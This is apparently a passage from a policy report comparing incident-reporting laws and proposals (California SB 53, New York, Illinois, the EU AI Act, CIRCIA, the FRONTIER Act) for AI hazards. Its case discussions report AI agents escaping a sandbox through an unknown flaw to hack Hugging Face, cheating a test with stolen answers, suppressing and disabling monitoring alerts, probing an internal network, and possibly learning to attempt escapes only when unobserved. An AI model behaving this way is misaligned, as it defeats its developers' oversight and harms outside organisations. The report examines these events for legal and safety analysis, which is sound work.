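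The delay partly reflects how many companies the rule would cover. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate of about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Companies objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other duties. A law covering only frontier model developers would avoid much of this argument because it would apply to perhaps one or two dozen companies.

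The protection CIRCIA gives companies that report may be its most useful feature for AI. Nobody can use a company's report as evidence in a lawsuit or sue the company just for filing it, though a plaintiff who learns about the breach another way can still sue over it. If CISA suspects that a company has not reported a breach, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena, and it may pass what it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors. In the earlier disclosure model, the protection lowers *C*, the cost of disclosing, and the subpoena power raises *K*, the extra cost of being caught.

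### Have breach laws reduced harm?

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of the American laws, found a small benefit. It used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, it could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The paper attributes up to 35 percent of known identity thefts to corporate breaches. At that upper figure, the reduction would be about 2 percent of all identity theft.

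Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, because a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and complain. That would make the laws look less effective than they were. A national company may also have written to customers in every state because one state required it, which would shrink the measured difference between states.

Later studies of breach notification laws are no more encouraging. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) found, in data from 2005 to 2017, that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no longer-term decrease in the misuse of data. The result on numbers is hard to interpret, because a reporting law can reveal more breaches while the true number falls,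 but the result on misuse is more worrying. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent standards and poor publicity may have made the laws ineffective.

These results give only weak guidance on AI. Nobody can cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number after a warning. But a report of the theft could alert every other developer to the same intruder, which a letter to a cardholder doesn't do.

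Compliance with the GDPR also seems uneven across countries, even though they share the same legal text. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 33,000 breach notifications in the Netherlands in the year to January 2025, and about 28,000 in Germany, which has more than four times as many people. Dutch companies may suffer more breaches, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. German companies may report a smaller share of their breaches, or the two countries may interpret the exemption for breaches "unlikely to result in a risk" differently.

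### Uber's concealed breach

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, that they had taken company data. They had records on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency roughly ten days earlier.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who find flaws without stealing anything. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected. The breach became public a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over and the company had investigated.

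Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan wasn't prosecuted for missing a reporting deadline. If the FTC had not already been investigating Uber, prosecutors could not have charged him with obstruction and would have had a harder case.

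State laws clearly required Uber to notify drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken, and it didn't. Uber may have thought discovery was unlikely, since it had paid the hackers to keep quiet and the victims had no way of knowing. According to US prosecutors, the hackers went on to break into other technology companies after Uber failed to report them.

Large penalties might have changed the decision, but regulators often impose small ones. Under the GDPR, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1 billion. That is about the penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile in the earlier example, where a theft of weights had a 5 percent chance of coming out. But the Dutch regulator fined Booking.com only €475,000 for reporting a breach 22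 days late. A company that expects a fine of that size for silence has little financial reason to report a serious incident that nobody else is likely to find.

### Duplicate reports, early filings and watching attackers

A company with one breach may have to file several reports. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Some of this duplication has a purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often call for opposite designs, so governments may need separate systems. But governments can keep the systems separate without making a company enter the same facts on several forms during an attack.

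The Cyber Resilience Act's remedy is a single platform where a manufacturer files one notification, which authorities then share with their counterparts in other countries, unlike under the GDPR and NIS2 (Mondaq, *It's LIVE*, 2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this approach to a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. CIRCIA would instead excuse a company that has made a similar report to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026), but the rule is not yet public, so his claim cannot be checked.

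Short deadlines can also lead companies to publish before they know much. After the SEC rule took effect in December 2023, several companies used the form for material incidents to disclose attacks they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could distinguish them from those found to be material.

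Five banking and financial trade associations want the SEC to rescind the disclosure rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to cover only incidents that result in "actual harm" and material disruption, according to freewritings.law. That would give the rule a harm threshold. This might matter little to investors, who mainly need to know about losses. But the same change to a report meant for a safety regulator would remove the early warnings that make the report useful.

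The associations also argue that detailed disclosures can serve as a "roadmap for threat actors", in the words of ICBA (2026), which represents community banks. In November 2023 the ransomware group BlackCat complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack in time. The SEC's disclosure rule had not yet taken effect, but the group had seen that a deadline could put pressure on a victim to pay.

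Both problems are less serious when the first report goes to a regulator in confidence, because neither investors nor attackers see it unless it leaks. Even sharing a report between authorities can spread the details of an unpatched flaw, so the Cyber Resilience Act lets the national team that receives it delay passing it on, on narrow security grounds. The manufacturer must still send its report on time.

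## What AI laws require developers to report, and what they leave out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a reporting duty that applies before anyone has identified a victim, but lawmakers have mostly not imposed a similar duty on AI developers. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. Most of that definition depends on harm. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

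### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of weights: someone accesses, changes or copies the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- mass harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises, and harm results;
- loss of control: somebody loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
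- deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole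 $900 million on its own initiative would not meet this definition if nobody got hurt.

The mass-harm clause doesn't state how much harm must result. A developer might have to report an attack that injured two people if it came from a risk that could have injured hundreds. But Arnold and Llerena read the clause as requiring harm on the full scale, which is probably the more natural reading.

The deception clause is therefore the only one that can apply before anyone gets hurt. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to consider the definition of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive the reports must publish any changes they recommend to the law as a whole.

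### Does a theft of weights have to injure someone?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, as California's law does. Some summaries of these laws omit that condition. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, for example, lists "unauthorized access to model weights" as reportable and does not mention injury.

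SB 53 itself may have caused some of the confusion, because it defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code governs reporting and requires death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition also covers thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it extends to general-purpose models below the frontier.

The Labor Code uses the broader definition only to decide which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of the incidents it covers. The definition doesn't create a duty to report, so if a thief used stolen weights to defraud a bank of $10 million and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to tell California about the theft.

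In California, a protected employee can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been injured. An employee could therefore lawfully disclose a dangerous theft that the company had no duty to report. Illinois has a similar protection, but New York's act has no equivalent section.

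### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The laws differ more in their procedures than in their definitions. The Illinois penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the rest of the table comes from the legal texts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
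| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

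Suppose a developer knows that someone stole its weights in March. In August it reads that an unidentified AI model helped with a ransomware attack in which a patient died. Under California's wording, the developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident, because nobody has shown that its model was involved. In Illinois it would have to ask whether the facts it has learned support a reasonable belief, and they might if the attack resembled what its model can do. The developer still wouldn't have to look for more facts.

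New York's wording is less clear about when the 72 hours begin. Under the codified version, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), they run from either the developer's determination that an incident has occurred or the point at which it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. The section doesn't specify which date applies if they differ. A developer that had grounds for belief on 1 March but only determined on 21 March that an incident had occurred might claim that the 72 hours began on the later date, although this would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless.

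In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it finds that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone. This rule mainly covers incidents that have already caused harm and might cause more, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. A theft of weights that could kill people tomorrow doesn't qualify until it has killed or injured somebody, unless the deception clause also applies.

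The report can be very short. States must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may add to a report later but don't have to. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit power to demand more detail.

Members of the public, including victims and outside researchers, can use the same reporting channels. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. A hospital reporting a case would also have to explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it usually couldn't do without the developer's records.

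### Confidential reports and small fines

All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the annual summaries contain only anonymised totals. These protections should reduce the loss of reputation that deters developers from reporting. However, officials may still share the reports with other parts of government, and SB 53, unlike CIRCIA, has no rule to keep a company's report from being used as evidence against it. In Illinois, the developer must send its report straight to the attorney general, who can also sue for penalties. NASA's reporting system for pilots avoids this problem because the body that receives the reports doesn't punish anyone.

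The penalties do little to offset these risks. In the earlier example, the developer would disclose only if it thought the incident had more than a 45 percent chance of coming out. Adding California's maximum penalty to the cost of getting caught lowers that threshold to about 44.6 percent. If a developer broke the law in all three states and each imposed its maximum penalty for a first violation, the threshold would be about 43.7 percent.

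These laws may have more influence than the calculation suggests. Some companies obey reporting laws whatever the fine, and a developer found to have broken the law could lose customers. Still, a developer that cares only about money has little to fear from a million-dollar penalty. In California and New York, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but the penalty for failing to do so applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

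### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also lets California learn about hazards even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but developers there need the agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

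This requirement covers models that the public can't use yet, and most of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. An assessment could describe agents getting around oversight before they had attacked anyone. For example, on 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents probing the company's internal network. If OpenAI sent summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, California could have received that warning three days later, or at the end of September if it missed the June cut-off.

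It might not have appeared at all. The law requires developers to summarise their assessments but not to list warning signs, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need even to stop the test. A company could also have less to summarise if it made fewer assessments. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage risk from internal use, but each developer decides how demanding its framework is.

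California allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but its list of documents they may share omits the summaries. Illinois's list also omits them, but New York explicitly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions on sharing confusing, because surprising results from internal models may be the information that national security officials most need.

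### The Hugging Face breach, clause by clause

SB 53 was the only one of these state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under this definition.

| Clause | Facts that matter | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Nobody died or was injured | No |
| Mass harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but the damage was far below the threshold | No |
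| Loss of control | Agents escaped their test environment, but nobody died or was injured | No |
| Deception | Agents got past OpenAI's controls, but may not have deceived it | Unclear |

The breach closely matches the kind of conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, because models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without supervision. It fails the mass-harm clause only because its scale was too small. It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies, because the event must meet every part of it.

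OpenAI would first have to decide whether the agents deceived it. They tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which resembles cheating in an exam. But Arnold and Llerena suggest that the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Deception is hard to define for an AI system, particularly if it depends on the system's intentions.

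It is easier to show that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls. The company had confined them to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

The clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, so its lawyers could argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the test set specific tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, OpenAI hadn't designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

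Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the most difficult condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also increases the possible consequences of its actions. But one could reasonably argue that the clause concerns what the event shows about future risk, not how much harm it did, and that a real break-in by escaped agents is better evidence of that risk than a test score.

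The breach could therefore be reportable, but a developer could also conclude in good faith that it wasn't. Requiring several uncertain conditions at once makes this more likely. If a lawyer gave each of the four conditions an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24 percent. Some of the conditions also depend on facts that an investigation would have to establish, even though the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

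A different event may fit the deception clause better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring, but to fit the clause it would still have to involve deception and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

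Even if the Hugging Face breach was reportable, SB 53 would have added little. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, but by 21 July it had already published an account that contained more than the law requires. The reporting duty would matter more for an incident that the developer preferred not to disclose.

### California sued under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims: that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts of the suit don't mention a failure to report under SB 53, and California doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the breach met the law's definition.

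The state may have chosen its claims because it considered SB 53's reporting duty a weak basis for a case, but it may have had other reasons. Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides for a civil penalty. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is 400 times that amount, though a court might count many violations under the state's claims.

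Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of others. SB 53 had by then been in force for more than ten months. If most of these incidents fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI could withhold the details without breaking the reporting rule.

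OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

The shortage of detail is a problem for a law that is supposed to produce evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way for governments to learn about AI risks before deciding on further rules. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

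### Two duties in the EU

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties that use the same definition of a *serious incident*. The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum of 50 people or a billion dollars, so it covers far more than the mass-harm clause in the state laws, but it still depends on harm.

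Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The system's provider must inform a national authority once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten if someone died, and within two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

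Article 73 is probably of little practical use for now. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for most systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so until they apply, it is unclear who would have to report.

Article 55 is more relevant to frontier developers, and the delay doesn't affect it. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, belongs to this group. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Commission can fine a developer that breaks this rule up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,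 whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, more than the cost of disclosure in most of the earlier examples.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with Article 55. It sets these limits for an initial report, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
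- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code's five-day limit for reporting a theft of model weights is the clearest exception to the harm thresholds in AI law. A developer that has signed the code can recognise a theft from its own records and report it without waiting to learn what the thief does. But the code applies its reporting limits to "serious incidents", and the Act's definition of that term doesn't mention cybersecurity. A developer that wanted to stay silent could argue that a theft without known harm isn't a serious incident.

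The Hugging Face breach raised the same question. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, since the breach led to no death, injury or other listed harm. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI, which had signed the code, notified the AI Office anyway, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

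A short or unclear notice can therefore still be useful if the authority that receives it can ask questions. OpenAI's decision to notify doesn't settle what the law requires. The company may have believed it had a duty, or it may have wanted to stay on good terms with a regulator that would soon have heard about the breach from the news.

### Warnings without a federal duty

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, according to Fischer and Presta. They also doubt that federal hacking law would cover such cases, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to prove when an AI system acts by itself. CIRCIA, once in force, will mainly require the company that suffers a cyberattack to report it, so a developer whose agents broke into somebody else's network might not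 have to report anything.

Two cases show how much discretion this leaves. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Both delays were much longer than those in the cases OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer, which were reported within a few days of being noticed. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident of this kind has clearly met the states' definition, so the state laws would probably not have shortened either delay.

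The White House Super Intelligence Force's October warning about delayed notification doesn't by itself create a legal duty. Stan reports that on 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

Companies still have some reason to take the warning seriously. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceptive practices. Another, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI developers would give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems. Developers can often recognise these events before they know of any harm, so the system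 could cover more of the hazard stage than the state laws do. But without new legislation, developers would probably be free not to use it.

State law could eventually give a federal standard some legal force. California, New York and Illinois let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following federal rules or guidance that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. In California and New York, a developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the federal document violates state law, even if the document is only guidance. New York would still require a copy of each report. Using a federal standard could save companies from filing the same information several times, but the federal government would first have to produce a suitable one.

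Federal agencies may also be trying to make reporting less risky. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that in November the task force advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, for at least 12 months. The evidence is thin. Emergent, a software vendor, relies on an unnamed official and dates the task force's meeting to both a Thursday and 14 November, which was a Saturday. An official document would be needed to establish which incidents qualify and what protection companies would get. Even if the account is right, advice to federal agencies wouldn't protect a company from state officials or private plaintiffs. California, for example, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

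### Which hazards developers have to report

The table shows how the laws apply to events that have not yet caused confirmed harm. The "EU AI Act" column covers Articles 55 and 73 but not the code of practice, which binds only its signatories. US federal law has no column because it doesn't clearly require AI developers to report any of these events.

The biggest difference concerns stolen weights. A California developer that had signed the EU's code would have five days to tell the AI Office about a theft, but would not have to file an incident report with California unless someone died or was injured.

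| Event, with no confirmed harm | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights | No | Unclear | Yes, within five days |
| Agents escape a test and break into another company | Only if the deception clause applies | Unclear | Probably, within five days |
| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Not by itself |
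| A user gets expert-level help with a biological weapon | No | No | No |
| A developer's assessment finds a catastrophic risk from internal use | In a summary, normally every three months | No | Partly, in safety reports on models it releases |
| Reviewers flag a user who may be planning violence | No | No | No |
| More chatbot users show signs of psychosis | No | No | No |

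## What a duty to report hazards would contain, and the objections to it

In 2026, researchers, members of Congress and technology companies proposed ways to collect reports of dangerous AI events before anyone gets hurt. They disagree about which events to report, who should have to report them, and whether a law is needed.

GovAI, a research organisation, published its proposal in September 2026. It reports that California officials had said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, which may help explain why the state later sued OpenAI under older laws. GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

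1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

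*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), an older and broader proposal written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. The federal government would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt.

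The industry takes a narrower position. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum accepts formal reporting but wants precise definitions and a separate, voluntary channel for early warnings. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, offers a way to compare such proposals. From case studies of nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, they derive seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The three proposals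 differ most on these four points:

| | GovAI | Dixon and Frase | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Organisations, individuals and the public | Frontier developers |
| How close to harm | Near misses as well as harm | Harm | Events above a precise threshold |
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Both | Mandatory above the threshold, voluntary below it |
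| What follows | Investigation, repairs and shared lessons | Investigation by an independent agency | Response led by the developer |

### Choosing the trigger

Legislators have mostly written lists of reportable events. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, loss of control and unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable even if no one is hurt. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that an event under the deception clause must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk to be reportable.

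Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), has a longer list. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, some items are dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure, rather than events. A developer could discover these capabilities in its own tests, but it might have to file a report on every powerful new model.

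Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations have proposed a voluntary exchange called SAFE, described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that SAFE members would agree to report.

| Proposal | Reportable without confirmed harm | First report due | Recipient |
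|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Access to weights, loss of control, some deception | 72 hours | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Access to weights, attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, dangerous capabilities | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE | Unauthorised access to another organisation's system, certain near misses | 4 business days | Industry exchange |

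The main weakness of a list is that companies can exploit its gaps. Wei and Heim cite research on state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Under those laws, companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Developers would report unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and failures of safety or security. This could catch an event nobody had thought to list, but a developer would have to decide what the government would find surprising, even if it has little reason to report. Wei and Heim report that when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects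 carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that there were any defects, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults regulators had identified.

These approaches can be combined. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control at a minimum, and they want an agency to have limited power to revise the rules. The agency could use their test to update the list, and developers could work from the list.

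The wording of each item matters as much as the choice between a list and a test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but recommends defining the term to make this clear. SAFE's wording is easier to apply because an engineer can check the logs to see whether an agent entered someone else's system. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to Axios, so nobody would need to decide whether the agent meant to deceive its developer.

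### Near misses and floods of reports

The proposals disagree most about near misses. GovAI would require by law that they be reported. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because it expects broad definitions to produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones. Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, although governments could make them mandatory.

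The Forum's concern is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. But the number of reports depends on what counts as a near miss. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tests a month, and agents try to get past a restriction in 1,000 of them but succeed in ten. The developer would file 1,000 reports a month if the law covered every attempt, but only ten if it covered just the successes. The developer could include the number of blocked attempts in a quarterly summary, so the regulator would still see a sudden rise.

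Arnold and Llerena also expect some kinds of events to become less important to report once people understand them. An agency that could remove those events from the reporting list would have another way to limit the number of reports.

Voluntary reporting avoids the problem but may collect very little. The US railway regulator copied NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways, partly because competition discourages them from sharing information. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

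Requiring reports for only a short list of hazards, and taking voluntary reports of everything else, would limit both problems. CSET proposes a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, but Dixon and Frase define an incident by its harm, so their mandatory channel would have to be extended to hazards.

Even a mandatory system could give false reassurance. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer can reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by training it, perhaps unintentionally, to attempt them only when nobody is watching. The regulator would see fewer reports in both cases.

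### Which companies and models to cover

GovAI recommends that a reporting duty cover training, testing and internal use, and the incidents of 2026 directly support this. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking requests.

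People disagree more about how small a company the law should cover. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to substantial research spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill requires annual audits only of large developers, but anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents, whatever their revenue.

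Anthropic has shared a competing draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A frontier developer with $300 million in AI revenue and $800 million in research spending would have to report under the FRONTIER Act but not under this framework.

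Exempting small companies makes more sense for expensive audits than for a short notice. A model stolen from a company with little revenue is just as dangerous as one stolen from a large company, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model is able to file a notice.

Matias and Zhang object that any duty based on training compute misses much of the danger, because it doesn't cover what agents do with smaller models and because the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. They would look at an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. The FRONTIER Act would make this gap harder to close, because its Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes.

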